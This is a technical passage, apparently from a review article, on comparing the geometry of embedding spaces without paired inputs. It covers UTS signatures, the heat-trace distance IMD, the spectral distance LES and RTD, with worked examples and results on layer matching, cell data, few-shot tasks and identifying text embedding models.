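|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.989 | 0.476 | 0.008 |
| Uniformity, predicted | −0.04 | −2.10 | −3.97 |
| Uniformity, reported | −0.04 | −2.06 | −3.92 |
| Spread, predicted | 1.01 | 1.69 | 2.70 |
| Spread, reported | 1.01 | 1.73 | 2.69 |

The reported extremes may not all come from the same spaces, but their match means that uniformity and spread can add little information to mean similarity. A plain sum still counts them separately. If two spaces differ only in density, that difference enters the UTS distance at least four times, through mean similarity, uniformity, spread and mean lifetime.

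IsoScore falls as an embedding's width and effective rank rise, and Rottach and colleagues conclude that larger embeddings are less isotropic. This may be partly arithmetic, because the width appears in the denominator of IsoScore, so a space can use more directions than another and still score lower if it uses a smaller fraction of those it has. The link between isotropy and clustering has a firmer basis. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) shows that one cannot in general maximise both IsoScore and the silhouette score, since tight clusters require small distances within each group and isotropy requires large ones.

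Although the signature is redundant, four numbers may not be enough to replace it. Principal component analysis ranks combinations of the signature's values by how much they vary, and a combination that varies little may still separate two particular models. Rottach and colleagues identified models less accurately with five components than with the full signature.

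## How do heat-diffusion spectra compare two unpaired spaces?

Whereas UTS combines many separately calculated descriptors, diffusion methods start from a single process, the spread of heat from point to point across the cloud. How fast the heat spreads depends on the cloud's dimension, clusters and proportions, and the eigenvalues of one matrix capture much of this information. Two distances between unpaired spaces use such eigenvalues. Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues introduced the intrinsic multi-scale distance (IMD) in *The Shape of Data* (2019), and Shnitzer and colleagues introduced the log-Euclidean signature distance (LES).

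### Heat on a graph of neighbours

The first step is to turn the cloud into a graph that heat can flow along. An edge joins two points if either is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours. IMD uses *k* = 5. The graph records which points are close but not how close they are, so it stays the same when the cloud moves, rotates, changes scale or gains empty dimensions.

Write *d*ᵢ for the number of edges at point *i*. The normalised graph Laplacian is the *n* × *n* matrix *L* with

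$$L_{ii}=1,\qquad L_{ij}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\ \text{ if an edge joins } i \text{ and } j,\qquad L_{ij}=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ lie between 0 and 2. Each eigenvector φᵢ is a pattern of hot and cold over the points, and as the heat spreads the pattern fades at the rate λᵢ:

$$H_t=e^{-tL}=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}\,\varphi_i\varphi_i^{\top}.$$

Heat patterns with larger eigenvalues fade faster. The eigenvalue is near 0 when a pattern changes little from neighbour to neighbour, and larger when hot points have cold neighbours.

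It may help to picture a walker who jumps to a random neighbour about once per unit of time. The *i*-th diagonal entry of *H*ₜ is the probability that a walker who started at point *i* is at *i* at time *t*. Adding these probabilities over all the points gives the heat trace:

$$h(t)=\mathrm{tr}\,H_t=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

If four points form a ring, each with an edge to the next, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the heat trace at *t* = 1 is 1 + 2e⁻¹ + e⁻² ≈ 1.87. Deleting two opposite edges leaves two separate pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the trace at *t* = 1 rises to 2 + 2e⁻² ≈ 2.27, because a walker on a pair can only jump to the other point and back.

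At very short times, the heat trace depends only on local structure. Expanding the exponentials gives

$$h(t)\approx n-nt+\frac{t^2}{2}\sum_i\lambda_i^2.$$

The first two terms are the same for every graph with *n* points and no isolated ones. The third depends on how many edges meet at the two ends of each edge.

At long times, every term with a positive eigenvalue vanishes. A graph has one zero eigenvalue for each connected component, so the trace tends to the number of components, which is 1 for the ring and 2 for the pairs. Graphs of real data rarely split into separate components. Tsitsulin and colleagues cite a result that a random neighbour graph is connected once the number of neighbours *k* reaches log *n*/log 7, so five neighbours are enough for up to 16,807 points, and their own graphs were all connected. If a few edges join otherwise separate clusters, a walker takes a long time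 to leave its starting cluster, so the trace stays near the number of clusters for a long time before it falls to 1.

These eigenvalues matter beyond the particular sample because of a theorem by Belkin and Niyogi, which Tsitsulin and colleagues restate. Suppose the points come from a smooth surface of any dimension and are linked with weights that fall off with distance. As the sample grows and the range of the links shrinks at a suitable rate, each eigenvalue of the graph approaches the corresponding eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which governs how heat spreads on the surface. Two separate samples from the same surface should therefore have similar spectra even if they share no points. Tsitsulin and colleagues cite a similar result for nearest-neighbour graphs when the intrinsic dimension is high enough.

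Graph time has to be rescaled before it matches time on a surface, because the surface's eigenvalues grow without limit while those of the normalised graph Laplacian never exceed 2. IMD doesn't rescale it, so *t* = 1 means about one jump between neighbours, however large the cloud is.

### From Gromov-Wasserstein to IMD

Mémoli, in *Spectral Gromov-Wasserstein Distances for Shape Matching*, adapted the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to heat. Instead of the distance between two points, he used the heat kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′, *t*), the amount of heat that gets from *x* to *x*′ in time *t*. A good coupling of spaces *M* and *N* should match pairs of points between which heat flows equally well:

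$$d(M,N)=\min_{\pi}\ \sup_{t>0}\ e^{-2(t+1/t)}\,\bigl\|k_M(x,x',t)-k_N(y,y',t)\bigr\|.$$

The coupling π matches *x* with *y* and *x*′ with *y*′, and the norm summarises the mismatch over all such pairs. The supremum is the greatest weighted mismatch over all times. Mémoli proved that this distance is zero only for isometric shapes, but computing it requires a search over couplings.

We can avoid the search by settling for a lower bound. Suppose the norm is the worst mismatch over all pairs. This includes the cases where *x*′ is *x* and *y*′ is *y*, so the worst mismatch is at least |*k*_M(*x*, *x*, *t*) − *k*_N(*y*, *y*, *t*)| for every matched *x* and *y*. It is therefore also at least the average of these differences. Every coupling preserves the weights of the points, so the average of *k*_M(*x*, *x*, *t*) is always the heat trace of *M*, and likewise for *N*. Hence, whichever coupling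 is best,

$$d(M,N)\ \ge\ \sup_{t>0}\ e^{-2(t+1/t)}\,\bigl|h_M(t)-h_N(t)\bigr|.$$

IMD is the right-hand side, computed from the neighbour graphs of the two clouds. It needs one curve from each space and no pairs.

Tsitsulin and colleagues state the inequality for the root-mean-square mismatch, but it can fail for that norm. Two circles of different sizes, with their points matched by angle, give a counterexample. The larger circle has smaller eigenvalues throughout, so each eigenvalue contributes a difference δᵢ of the same sign. The heat traces differ by Σδᵢ, but the root-mean-square mismatch is √(Σδᵢ²), which is smaller. IMD is still a reasonable way to compare two curves, but it is a lower bound only for the worst-case version of the distance.

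The table applies the formula to the ring and the two pairs.

| Time *t* | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat trace of the ring | 3.628 | 1.871 | 1.102 | 1.000 |
| Heat trace of the two pairs | 3.637 | 2.271 | 2.005 | 2.000 |
| Difference | 0.009 | 0.400 | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| Weight | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 | 0.0013 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Weighted difference | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0073 | 0.0011 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

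The difference between the traces grows with time, but the weight peaks at *t* = 1 and falls off steeply on both sides. The IMD between the two graphs is the largest weighted difference, 0.0084, which occurs at *t* ≈ 1.28. By *t* = 10 the traces clearly distinguish the graph with one component from the graph with two, but the weighting removes almost all of that difference.

Some damping at short times is necessary because the heat trace of a smooth surface goes to infinity as *t* goes to 0. Tsitsulin and colleagues add that this damping makes the distance insensitive to local perturbations. Damping at long times, however, makes the distance less sensitive to clusters, which show up in the trace at large *t*. To describe the clusters in a dataset, Tsitsulin and colleagues inspect that part of the curve directly. IMD mostly compares the structure within a few jumps of each point, which is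 a small neighbourhood in a cloud of 10,000 points.

The heat trace also starts at *n*, so a larger sample has a higher curve. A fair comparison needs samples of equal size or some normalisation, such as dividing the trace by *n*. With at least five edges at every point, each jump has at most a one-in-five chance of landing on the walker's starting point, so the formula can't give an IMD above about 12 for two samples of 10,000 points. Tsitsulin and colleagues report values up to 118 for samples of that size, so their software probably scales the curves differently. Comparisons between IMD values are safest when the values come from the same software and sample size.

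### Estimating the trace with random vectors

Computing all *n* eigenvalues takes on the order of *n*³ operations, or 10¹² for 10,000 points. IMD uses only the sum of the exponentiated eigenvalues, which is the trace of *H*ₜ and can be estimated with random vectors. If each entry of a vector *v* is randomly +1 or −1, the product *v*ᵀ*H*ₜ*v* contains every diagonal entry of *H*ₜ once, plus off-diagonal entries with random signs. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average, so the expected value of the product is the trace.

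On the ring at *t* = 1, half of the 16 possible sign vectors give exactly 1.87. The others give 0.54, 1.47 or 4, and the average over all 16 is 1.87. Large graphs have too many sign vectors to try them all, so IMD averages over 100 random ones by default.

We also need to compute *v*ᵀ*H*ₜ*v* without first computing the matrix exponential. The Lanczos algorithm multiplies *v* by *L* repeatedly, ten times by default, and condenses the results into a 10 × 10 matrix. If that small matrix has eigenvalues θⱼ, and τⱼ is the first component of each unit eigenvector, then

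$$v^{\top}e^{-tL}v\ \approx\ \|v\|^2\sum_{j=1}^{10}\tau_j^2\,e^{-\theta_j t}.$$

The same θⱼ and τⱼ apply to every *t*, so one run per vector gives the whole curve. Each row of *L* has only a few nonzero entries, so every multiplication is fast and the total computation grows in proportion to *n*.

The random vectors contribute most of the error. Tsitsulin and colleagues' theoretical bound requires about 10,000 vectors to get within 1%, but in practice they found an error of about 0.1% with 100. Finding the neighbours is then the slowest step. An exact search compares all pairs of points, while approximate methods take nearly linear time and added no variance in the paper's tests.

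### LES: comparing the eigenvalues one by one

LES uses a different matrix, the diffusion operator, which links all pairs of points instead of only close neighbours. The affinity of two points is

$$K_{ij}=\exp\bigl(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

where σ² is twice the median squared distance, so rescaling the cloud changes nothing. Shnitzer and colleagues divide each entry by the sums of its row and its column, which reduces the effect of uneven sampling. They then divide each row by its new sum. The rows now add up to 1, and each one gives the probabilities of a random walker's next position. A final change of variables makes the matrix symmetric without altering its eigenvalues. In the resulting matrix *W*, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the rest lie between 0 and 1.

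If we had paired points, we could compare two such matrices entry by entry. Shnitzer and colleagues chose to do this after taking logarithms, because earlier studies of medical images and other data had found that this works better than comparing the raw entries. The logarithm of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue with its logarithm. The log-Euclidean distance is then

$$d_{LE}(W_1,W_2)=\|\log W_1-\log W_2\|_F.$$

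It still needs pairs, since row *i* of both matrices has to describe the same point. A standard inequality removes this requirement. For any two symmetric matrices *A* and *B* of the same size, with eigenvalues αᵢ and βᵢ in decreasing order,

$$\|A-B\|_F^2\ \ge\ \sum_i(\alpha_i-\beta_i)^2.$$

The bound follows from multiplying out the left-hand side. The sums of the squared entries of *A* and *B* equal Σαᵢ² and Σβᵢ², so only the cross term depends on how the eigenvectors line up. The cross term is a weighted sum of the products αᵢβⱼ, and the weights in every row and column add up to 1. This sum is greatest when all the weight is on the products that match the largest eigenvalue of *A* with the largest of *B*, the second with the second, and so on, which gives the right-hand side. Renumbering the points doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the bound holds for every possible pairing.

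In the example of the ring and the two pairs, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the heat matrices at *t* = 1, so their logarithms are −*L*. The sorted eigenvalues of *L* are 0, 1, 1, 2 for the ring and 0, 0, 2, 2 for the two pairs. They differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the bound is √2 ≈ 1.41. Of the 24 ways to match the four points, 16 place the two separate edges on sides of the ring and give a log-Euclidean distance of √2. The other eight place them on the ring's diagonals and give a distance of √6 ≈ 2.45. The eigenvalues alone give the best value that any matching can reach here, but they don't identify which matchings reach it. In other cases no matching reaches the bound. Different shapes can also share all their eigenvalues, so a distance of zero between spectra doesn't prove that two spaces are isometric.

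Two adjustments make the bound practical:

$$d_{LES}(W_1,W_2)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl(\log(\lambda_i^{(1)}+\gamma)-\log(\lambda_i^{(2)}+\gamma)\Bigr)^2}.$$

The first adjustment keeps only the *K* largest eigenvalues, 200 or 500 in the experiments, so that clouds of different sizes have lists of the same length. For clouds of equal size, dropping the other eigenvalues can only lower the sum, so the sum remains a lower bound. The proof doesn't cover clouds of different sizes, for which LES just compares two lists.

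The second adjustment is the regulariser γ, a constant between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵ that is added to each eigenvalue before taking the logarithm. The smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and consist largely of noise and rounding error, but their logarithms can differ widely. For example, the logarithms of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹² differ by 4.6. Adding γ = 10⁻⁸ to both reduces the difference to about 0.01. The choice of γ therefore sets how small an eigenvalue can be and still affect LES. Shnitzer and colleagues recommend a larger value for noisier data.

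LES describes each cloud by the list of *K* logarithms and compares two clouds by the Euclidean distance between their lists. To find the eigenvalues quickly, it multiplies *W* by 2*K* random vectors and works with the much smaller result. It still has to compute the affinity of every pair of points, so doubling the sample roughly quadruples the work. For IMD with approximate neighbours, doubling the sample only about doubles the work.

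### How the two distances differ

The heat trace is Σλᵢᵗ, where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *W*. IMD sums these powers before comparing the spaces, so an excess in one part of the spectrum can cancel a shortfall in another. LES avoids this cancellation by comparing the eigenvalues position by position.

LES also gives small eigenvalues much more influence than the heat trace does. At *t* = 1, a change from 0.9 to 0.8 moves the heat trace by 0.1, while a change from 0.001 to 0.0001 moves it by less than 0.001. The logarithms change by 0.12 and 2.3, respectively. Small eigenvalues correspond to fine or thin features of the cloud, which barely affect a sum dominated by large eigenvalues.

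Shnitzer and colleagues tested these differences on tori, whose geometry they could control. One torus was the surface of a doughnut, 10 units from the centre of the hole to the middle of the tube, with a tube radius of 3. The other was its three-dimensional counterpart in four-dimensional space, with a third radius of 1. They copied each torus and multiplied the copy's smallest radius by a factor *c*. As *c* approaches 0, the copy of the doughnut shrinks to a circle, and the copy of the three-dimensional torus flattens into the doughnut. As *c* decreases, a good distance should therefore increase between each torus and its own copy, and decrease between the doughnut and the copy of the three-dimensional torus.

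They sampled 3,000 points from each torus independently, so the points were unpaired, and averaged the results over ten trials. LES and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance followed the expected trends, but the original IMD and the Geometry Score did not. The original IMD mainly reflected the difference in dimension and hardly changed with small changes in radius. LES also distinguished a change of dimension from a change of size over a wider range of *c* than the Gromov-Wasserstein distance did.

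As a control, the researchers put the eigenvalues of *W* into the IMD formula. The resulting distance also followed the expected trends, though over a narrower range than LES, so much of the improvement comes from the matrix, and the logarithm adds to it. This makes sense because the two graphs capture different scales. Points on the doughnut are roughly 0.6 apart and the tube is almost 19 in circumference, so a point and its five neighbours lie on a nearly flat patch whether the tube's radius is 3 or 1.5. The affinities in LES have a width σ of about 20, which is most of the way across the doughnut, so they reflect its overall proportions.

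A smaller test also suggests that the bound preserves the main trends in the full distance. Shnitzer and colleagues used 100 points on each torus with true partners and found that the log-Euclidean distance followed the same trends as LES. The paired spectral Gromov-Wasserstein distance separated dimension from size over a narrower range, much like the IMD formula with the eigenvalues of *W*. LES was also the least sensitive of the methods to the number of points sampled. However, tori are smooth, clean and low-dimensional, so the experiment doesn't show how well either distance works on noisy embeddings.

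### Running times

Shnitzer and colleagues timed the distance calculations in a study of few-shot learning, where an image classifier learns new categories from a few labelled examples. Each dataset had 3,000 images, which the network had turned into vectors of 2,560 numbers. Each new dataset was compared with ten reference datasets. These are the average times in one of the six settings.

| Method | Seconds per new dataset |
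|---|---|
| IMD | 16.1 |
| LES | 20.4 |
| Ordinary optimal transport | 31.0 |
| Geometry Score | 97.2 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | 1,591.8 |

Gromov-Wasserstein took 78 times as long as LES, but much of that gap comes from making ten comparisons. LES and IMD compute one descriptor for the new dataset, then compare it with ten stored descriptors in almost no time. Gromov-Wasserstein has to solve ten matching problems, at about 159 seconds each. For a single comparison between two new datasets, LES would have to compute two descriptors, which would take about 41 seconds, so it would be only about four times as fast as Gromov-Wasserstein.

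The advantage grows with the number of datasets. Shnitzer and colleagues also compared groups of cells from 39 points in time. Their method computes one descriptor for each time point, while Gromov-Wasserstein has to match each of the 741 pairs. They left Gromov-Wasserstein out of the experiment because it would have taken too long.

### Extensions since 2025

Goomanee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized infinite dimensional Alpha-Procrustes based geometries*, put a weight on each squared difference in LES:

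$$d^2=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\omega_i+\rho}\Bigl(\log(\lambda_i^{(1)}+\delta)-\log(\lambda_i^{(2)}+\delta)\Bigr)^2.$$

δ has the same role as γ, the ωᵢ can be random or learned from data, and ρ keeps any single weight from becoming too large. Goomanee and colleagues repeated the torus experiment with 2,000 points and ρ = 10,000. With random ωᵢ, the distances were lower and smoother than with LES, but they separated the tori less well. The lower values may be partly due to scale, because if the ωᵢ are small compared with ρ, the weights are nearly equal and the formula roughly divides LES by 100. Learning the ωᵢ restored the separation. They report that the random version works better on smaller samples, with ρ = 100, so weighting may be most useful when there are too few points to estimate the spectrum well.

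In *Metrics for Parametric Families of Networks* (2025), Gómez, Ma and colleagues define a broad family of Gromov-Wasserstein distances for spaces whose internal relations vary with a parameter, such as time. Mémoli's spectral distance belongs to this family. Other members average over times instead of taking the single worst time, so a difference at many scales counts for more than a difference at one. Computing these distances again requires searching for a coupling, which they do by gradient descent. They also prove lower bounds that can be computed in polynomial time.

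The ordinary Gromov-Wasserstein distance also has bounds that do not use heat. *A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) describes three, which go back to Mémoli. The simplest compares how far points typically are from the rest of their cloud. Another compares the distributions of all pairwise distances. The third takes each point's distribution of distances and finds the best matching between these distributions. This is an ordinary transport problem rather than a quadratic one.

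*Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) compares the distributions of whole distance tables, each recording the distances within a small random group of points. The result is always a lower bound on the Gromov-Wasserstein distance and approaches it as the groups grow. In principle, this is an advantage over IMD and LES, which cannot separate two shapes with the same spectrum, however many eigenvalues they use. But larger groups produce larger tables, which take more samples and computation to compare.

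Diffusion is also useful for paired data. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) rewrite CKA in terms of the transition probabilities of a random walk. Raising the transition matrix to the power *t* then gives a version of CKA that compares the relations between inputs after *t* steps. Like ordinary CKA, this version needs paired inputs.

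## How well do unpaired summaries perform in tests with known answers?

In 2022, Shnitzer and colleagues compared LES and IMD with CKA by repeating the layer-matching experiment of Kornblith and colleagues, in which CKA had found the corresponding layer almost every time. They trained ten image classifiers, each with ten layers, from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For every layer, they looked for the most similar layer in each of the other networks. A match was correct if both layers were at the same depth, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

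| Measure | Same 10,000 images | Different subsets of the images |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97.3% | not computable |
| LES | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| IMD | 85.2% | 81.0% |

Each of the 100 layers has a counterpart in nine other networks, which makes 900 matches. On the same images, CKA got about 24 wrong, LES 36 and IMD 133. All 900 matches come from the same ten networks, so a gap of 12 errors is weak evidence that CKA is better than LES. The gap between LES and IMD is much harder to attribute to chance.

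For the "different inputs" in the last column, each network processed its own random subset of 7,000 to 10,000 images. All the subsets came from the same 10,000 test images, so any two shared at least 4,000 images, and typically about 7,200. Someone who had kept track of the images could have run CKA on the shared ones. The result shows that LES works without the row labels and tolerates some variation in sampling, but the test didn't cover sets with no images in common or sets from different sources.

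Layer matching is also an easier test than it looks. It only requires LES to identify one of ten depths, and depth may affect the shape of the whole cloud, for example if later layers pull images of the same class together. If all ten networks reshape the cloud in the same way from layer to layer, a summary of its shape can identify the depth even when two networks put individual images in very different places. CKA's score, by contrast, depends on where each image goes.

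In a smaller experiment, Shnitzer and colleagues trained two copies of LeNet, a simple network, to read handwritten digits. With LES, every pair of corresponding layers was closer together than any pair of layers at different depths. IMD wrongly measured some adjacent layers as closer than corresponding ones, but did not make this error with layers further apart. The researchers describe both this experiment and the larger one as a sanity check.

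### Languages, cells and unfamiliar tasks

Other early tests used data with no known pairs. In 2019, Tsitsulin and colleagues applied IMD to word vectors for 16 languages, trained on each language's Wikipedia text. They expected related languages to be close together, and report that the IMD distances reflected the Slavic, Semitic and Romance groups. Two standard measures for image generators, the Fréchet and kernel inception distances, did not separate the languages into these groups.

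The evidence is a heat map of the distances, without a score such as how often a language's nearest neighbour belongs to its own family. The sample also includes only two Slavic languages (Polish and Russian), two Semitic (Arabic and Hebrew) and two Romance (Spanish and Portuguese), so the result for these three families depends mainly on three of the 120 distances.

Image generators provided a clearer test of IMD. Tsitsulin and colleagues trained a generator called WGAN and its improved version, WGAN-GP, on four image collections, and compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones. WGAN-GP's images were closer to the real ones on all four collections, both by IMD and by the two inception distances. On photographs of celebrities, for example, the IMD was 10.1 for WGAN and 2.8 for WGAN-GP.

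The measures differed in their sensitivity to blur. By the inception distances, slightly blurred CIFAR-10 images were further from the originals than images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With IMD, it took twice as much blur to get the same result. This lower sensitivity is an advantage if we care about how the images relate to one another, but a drawback if we want to judge picture quality.

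Shnitzer and colleagues tested LES on gene-expression data in which true partners never existed. The data came from about 250,000 mouse cells that were developing into various cell types. Other researchers had collected the cells over 18 days, in 39 groups of 2,000 to 12,000. Cells change gradually as they develop, so the distance between two groups should grow with the time between them. LES distances matched this pattern much better than those from IMD and the Geometry Score, and slightly better than those from ordinary optimal transport, even though optimal transport can use the actual expression level of each gene and LES uses only the distances between cells within a group.

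They then kept a different random selection of genes for each group, so that the groups had different numbers of coordinates. The correlation with time was 0.69 for LES and 0.27 for IMD, both slightly lower than before. Optimal transport needs a common space, so they could not apply it directly. But as in the layer-matching contest, the inputs overlapped heavily. Each selection kept at least 1,200 of the 1,500 genes, so any two groups shared at least 900, and they could have applied optimal transport to those shared genes.

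The few-shot experiment tested whether an unpaired distance could be used to predict failure before anyone labels the data. MetaOptNet, an image network, learns to produce vectors that make classes easy to separate. In each new task, a linear classifier learns from a few labelled examples of each of five classes, then sorts the remaining images. Accuracy tends to fall when the new classes are unlike those the network was trained on.

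Shnitzer and colleagues created 18 new tasks with five classes each, of which zero to five were unfamiliar. They computed each task's average distance to ten training tasks, without using any labels, and correlated these averages with the classifier's accuracy. A perfect warning signal would have a correlation of −1. The table gives the average correlations over 20 repetitions of the experiment, with five labelled examples per class, on two benchmarks. FC100's test classes were chosen to be unlike its training classes, while CIFAR-FS divides the classes at random.

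| Distance | FC100 | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| LES | −0.945 | −0.698 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein | −0.921 | −0.672 |
| Geometry Score | −0.570 | −0.034 |
| IMD | −0.303 | −0.015 |
| Ordinary optimal transport | 0.605 | 0.269 |

LES and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance are practically tied, since each method's results varied more between repetitions than the two methods differed from each other. LES is still the better choice when there are many comparisons to make, because it is much faster.

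The correlation of −0.945 on FC100 is partly due to the test's design. The tasks ranged from five familiar classes to five unfamiliar ones, so a distance that only detected the number of unfamiliar classes would also correlate with accuracy. On CIFAR-FS, where unfamiliar classes are less distinctive, LES accounts for about half of the variance in accuracy, compared with nine tenths on FC100.

LES probably succeeded because it responds to clusters. Shnitzer and colleagues give an example in which the training task's images formed five clear clusters and the classifier was 98.2% accurate. A new task with no visible clusters and 66.2% accuracy had an LES distance of 188.6 from the training task, while another with clear clusters and 96.0% accuracy had a distance of at most 3.5. IMD wrongly placed the task without clusters closer to the training task, at 3.5 compared with 12.6 for the other.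 This is consistent with IMD's weighting, which suppresses the part of the heat trace that reflects clusters.

Clusters may also explain why optimal transport has the wrong sign. If a new task forms tight clusters far from those of the training tasks, the transport distance between them is large, even though the new task's classes are easy to separate. If clustering does explain these results, a simple measure of it, such as the silhouette score, might predict accuracy about as well as LES, but the experiment did not include one.

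### Naming the model behind an embedding space

These tests used small image networks, word vectors and cells, but in 2025 Rottach and colleagues tested UTS on current text embedding models. They took three random samples from each combination of 27 models and 11 document collections, which gave 891 signatures. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to identify the model from the signature, using some collections for training and others for testing.

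Success was measured by balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers for each model, averaged over the models. Random forests were also trained to predict how well each space works for search, and their predictions were judged by rank correlation with actual performance. The correlations given here are for recall at 20, the share of relevant documents that appear among the first 20 results.

| Input | Naming the model (balanced accuracy) | Predicting search quality (rank correlation) |
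|---|---|---|
| Full signature | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Effective rank | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Mean similarity | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| IsoScore | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| TwoNN dimension | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Chance | 0.04 | 0 |

A forest classifier trained on the raw embeddings instead of the descriptors identified the correct model with a balanced accuracy of only 0.26. With only the five main components of the signature, the accuracy was 0.44.

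Some of this success could come from the embedding dimension, or width, which anyone with the vectors can count. The 27 models have nine different widths. Picking the same model every time for a given width would be right for nine models and wrong for 18, a balanced accuracy of 0.33. Effective rank does only a little better, and it correlates strongly with width because it can't exceed it. The full signature is twice as accurate as the width rule.

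As a control, Rottach and colleagues repeated the test among models of the same width, for the four widths with enough models.

| Width | Candidate models | Random guess | Full signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |
| 768 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.12 |
| 384 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |

The accuracies are higher than 0.66 partly because there are fewer candidates. The signature averages about 0.75 over these 20 models, while guessing within each width would average 0.20. The groups are small and some of the estimates are rough, but the shape of a space clearly carries information about the model beyond its width.

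The evidence that signatures reveal a model's architecture is much weaker. Text embedding models are either encoders, which process a passage in both directions at once, or decoders, which process it from left to right like the models behind chatbots. The signature separates the two with a balanced accuracy of 0.98, but so does effective rank alone. Rottach and colleagues attribute this to width, because the decoders generally have much longer vectors.

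Of the four widths in the control, only 1,024 includes both kinds of model, and accuracy at that width was 0.78 ± 0.26. Four of the five models of that width have the same architecture, so the classifier could succeed by recognising the one exception. A separate test held out whole models and reached 0.94, but most of those models could still be sorted by width. Activation functions, the simple non-linear steps inside a network, have a similar problem because models with the same architecture mostly use the same one.

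### Which descriptors do the work?

Rottach and colleagues removed groups of descriptors one after another and retrained the classifier each time.

| Descriptors removed so far | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Persistent homology | 0.64 |
| and intrinsic dimension | 0.62 |
| and density | 0.41 |
| and isotropy, leaving only effective rank | 0.39 |

Despite the method's name, its topological descriptors hardly affect the result. Removing them lowers accuracy by 0.02, which is about as much as accuracy varies between rounds of testing. They also require more computation than most of the other descriptors, so a user who only wants to identify models could probably leave them out.

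The order of removal affects the other figures. The homology statistics were removed first, and because they overlap with mean similarity, the density measures could compensate for their loss. When the density measures were removed later, the homology statistics were no longer available to compensate. The drop of 0.21 may therefore overstate what density contributes on its own. Removing each group separately from the full signature would test this.

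Scores also depend on the type of classifier. The random forest reached 0.66, a small neural network 0.57 and a nearest-neighbour classifier 0.49. The nearest-neighbour result is the most relevant to comparing spaces, because this classifier looks for the most similar signatures. A random forest uses labelled examples from every model to learn which descriptors to use and where to put the thresholds. UTS adds up the differences between two signatures without such training, so 0.49 is probably a better guide than 0.66 to how well the plain distance identifies a model.

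In every version of this test, the right answer was one of 27 models for which the classifier already had examples from other collections. The classifier had no way to label a space as coming from a model outside that list. All the collections were in English, except in an extra test on German legal documents with three models from the Qwen family. In that test, the classifier identified the right model for six of nine spaces, compared with three expected from guessing. The nine spaces were three samples from each of the three models, so the classifier may simply have recognised two models and missed the third.

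### Predicting search quality

A rank correlation of 0.70 with search performance would be useful if it held for new models, because measuring recall requires people to judge which documents answer which queries, while computing a signature requires only the vectors. Rottach and colleagues conclude that researchers can assess an embedding space on new tasks without such judgements.

The test held out document collections but not models. The forest was trained on every model's performance on the training collections, and a signature often identifies its model. The forest could therefore use the signature to identify a model on a new collection and predict that it would do about as well as before. We don't know how much of the 0.70 comes from this.

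One check would be to predict each model's performance from its average on the training collections, without any geometry. If that also gave about 0.70, the signature would add little for models that already have results. Another check would be to hold out whole families of models, since that is the case that matters to someone with a new model and no judged queries.

In a related experiment, Rottach and colleagues used the geometry around individual documents to predict which ones appear in search results far more often than others. For each space, they took the 100 documents that appeared most often among the top 100 results and the 100 that appeared least often, and computed a signature for the 100 nearest neighbours of each. A classifier told the two groups apart with an accuracy of 0.76 on unseen collections, where guessing would give 0.5. Documents that rarely appeared tended to lie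 in sparse regions.

### What do the pairs add?

In all these tests, the right answer was a label for a whole point cloud or neighbourhood, such as its depth, language or model. Critics object to using unpaired summaries when paired examples are available. Wang and Hu (*Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, 2026) write that methods such as IMD and the Geometry Score ignore valuable information about pairs, "often resulting in lower discriminative power". They recommend topological measures that use the pairs.

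These measures build on representation topology divergence (RTD), which Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues introduced in *Representation Topology Divergence* (2022). Ordinary persistent homology analyzes a single point cloud, whereas RTD compares how the inputs connect in one model with how they connect when a link in either model counts. To build the combined version, it uses the smaller of the two models' distances for each pair of inputs.

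A simplified version, RTD-lite, uses only connected components. It is the length of the shortest network that connects all the inputs in one model, minus the length of the shortest network when the distance between each pair of inputs is the smaller of the two models' distances. The toy models A and B from the first section show the effect of the pairing.

| Inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B | Smaller distance |
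|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The shortest network has length 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in both models, so an unpaired comparison of components finds no difference. For the smaller distances, the length is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and RTD-lite is 7 − 4 = 3. If both models had given each input the same number, it would be 0. (In practice, researchers first rescale the two sets of distances to make them comparable, which would not affect this comparison because both models have the same six distances.)

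Barannikov and colleagues tested paired and unpaired measures on synthetic point clouds made of clusters or rings, where the correct order of the changes was known. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and that order.

| Measure | Needs pairs | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | yes | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMD | no | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| CKA | yes | 0.23 | −0.2 |

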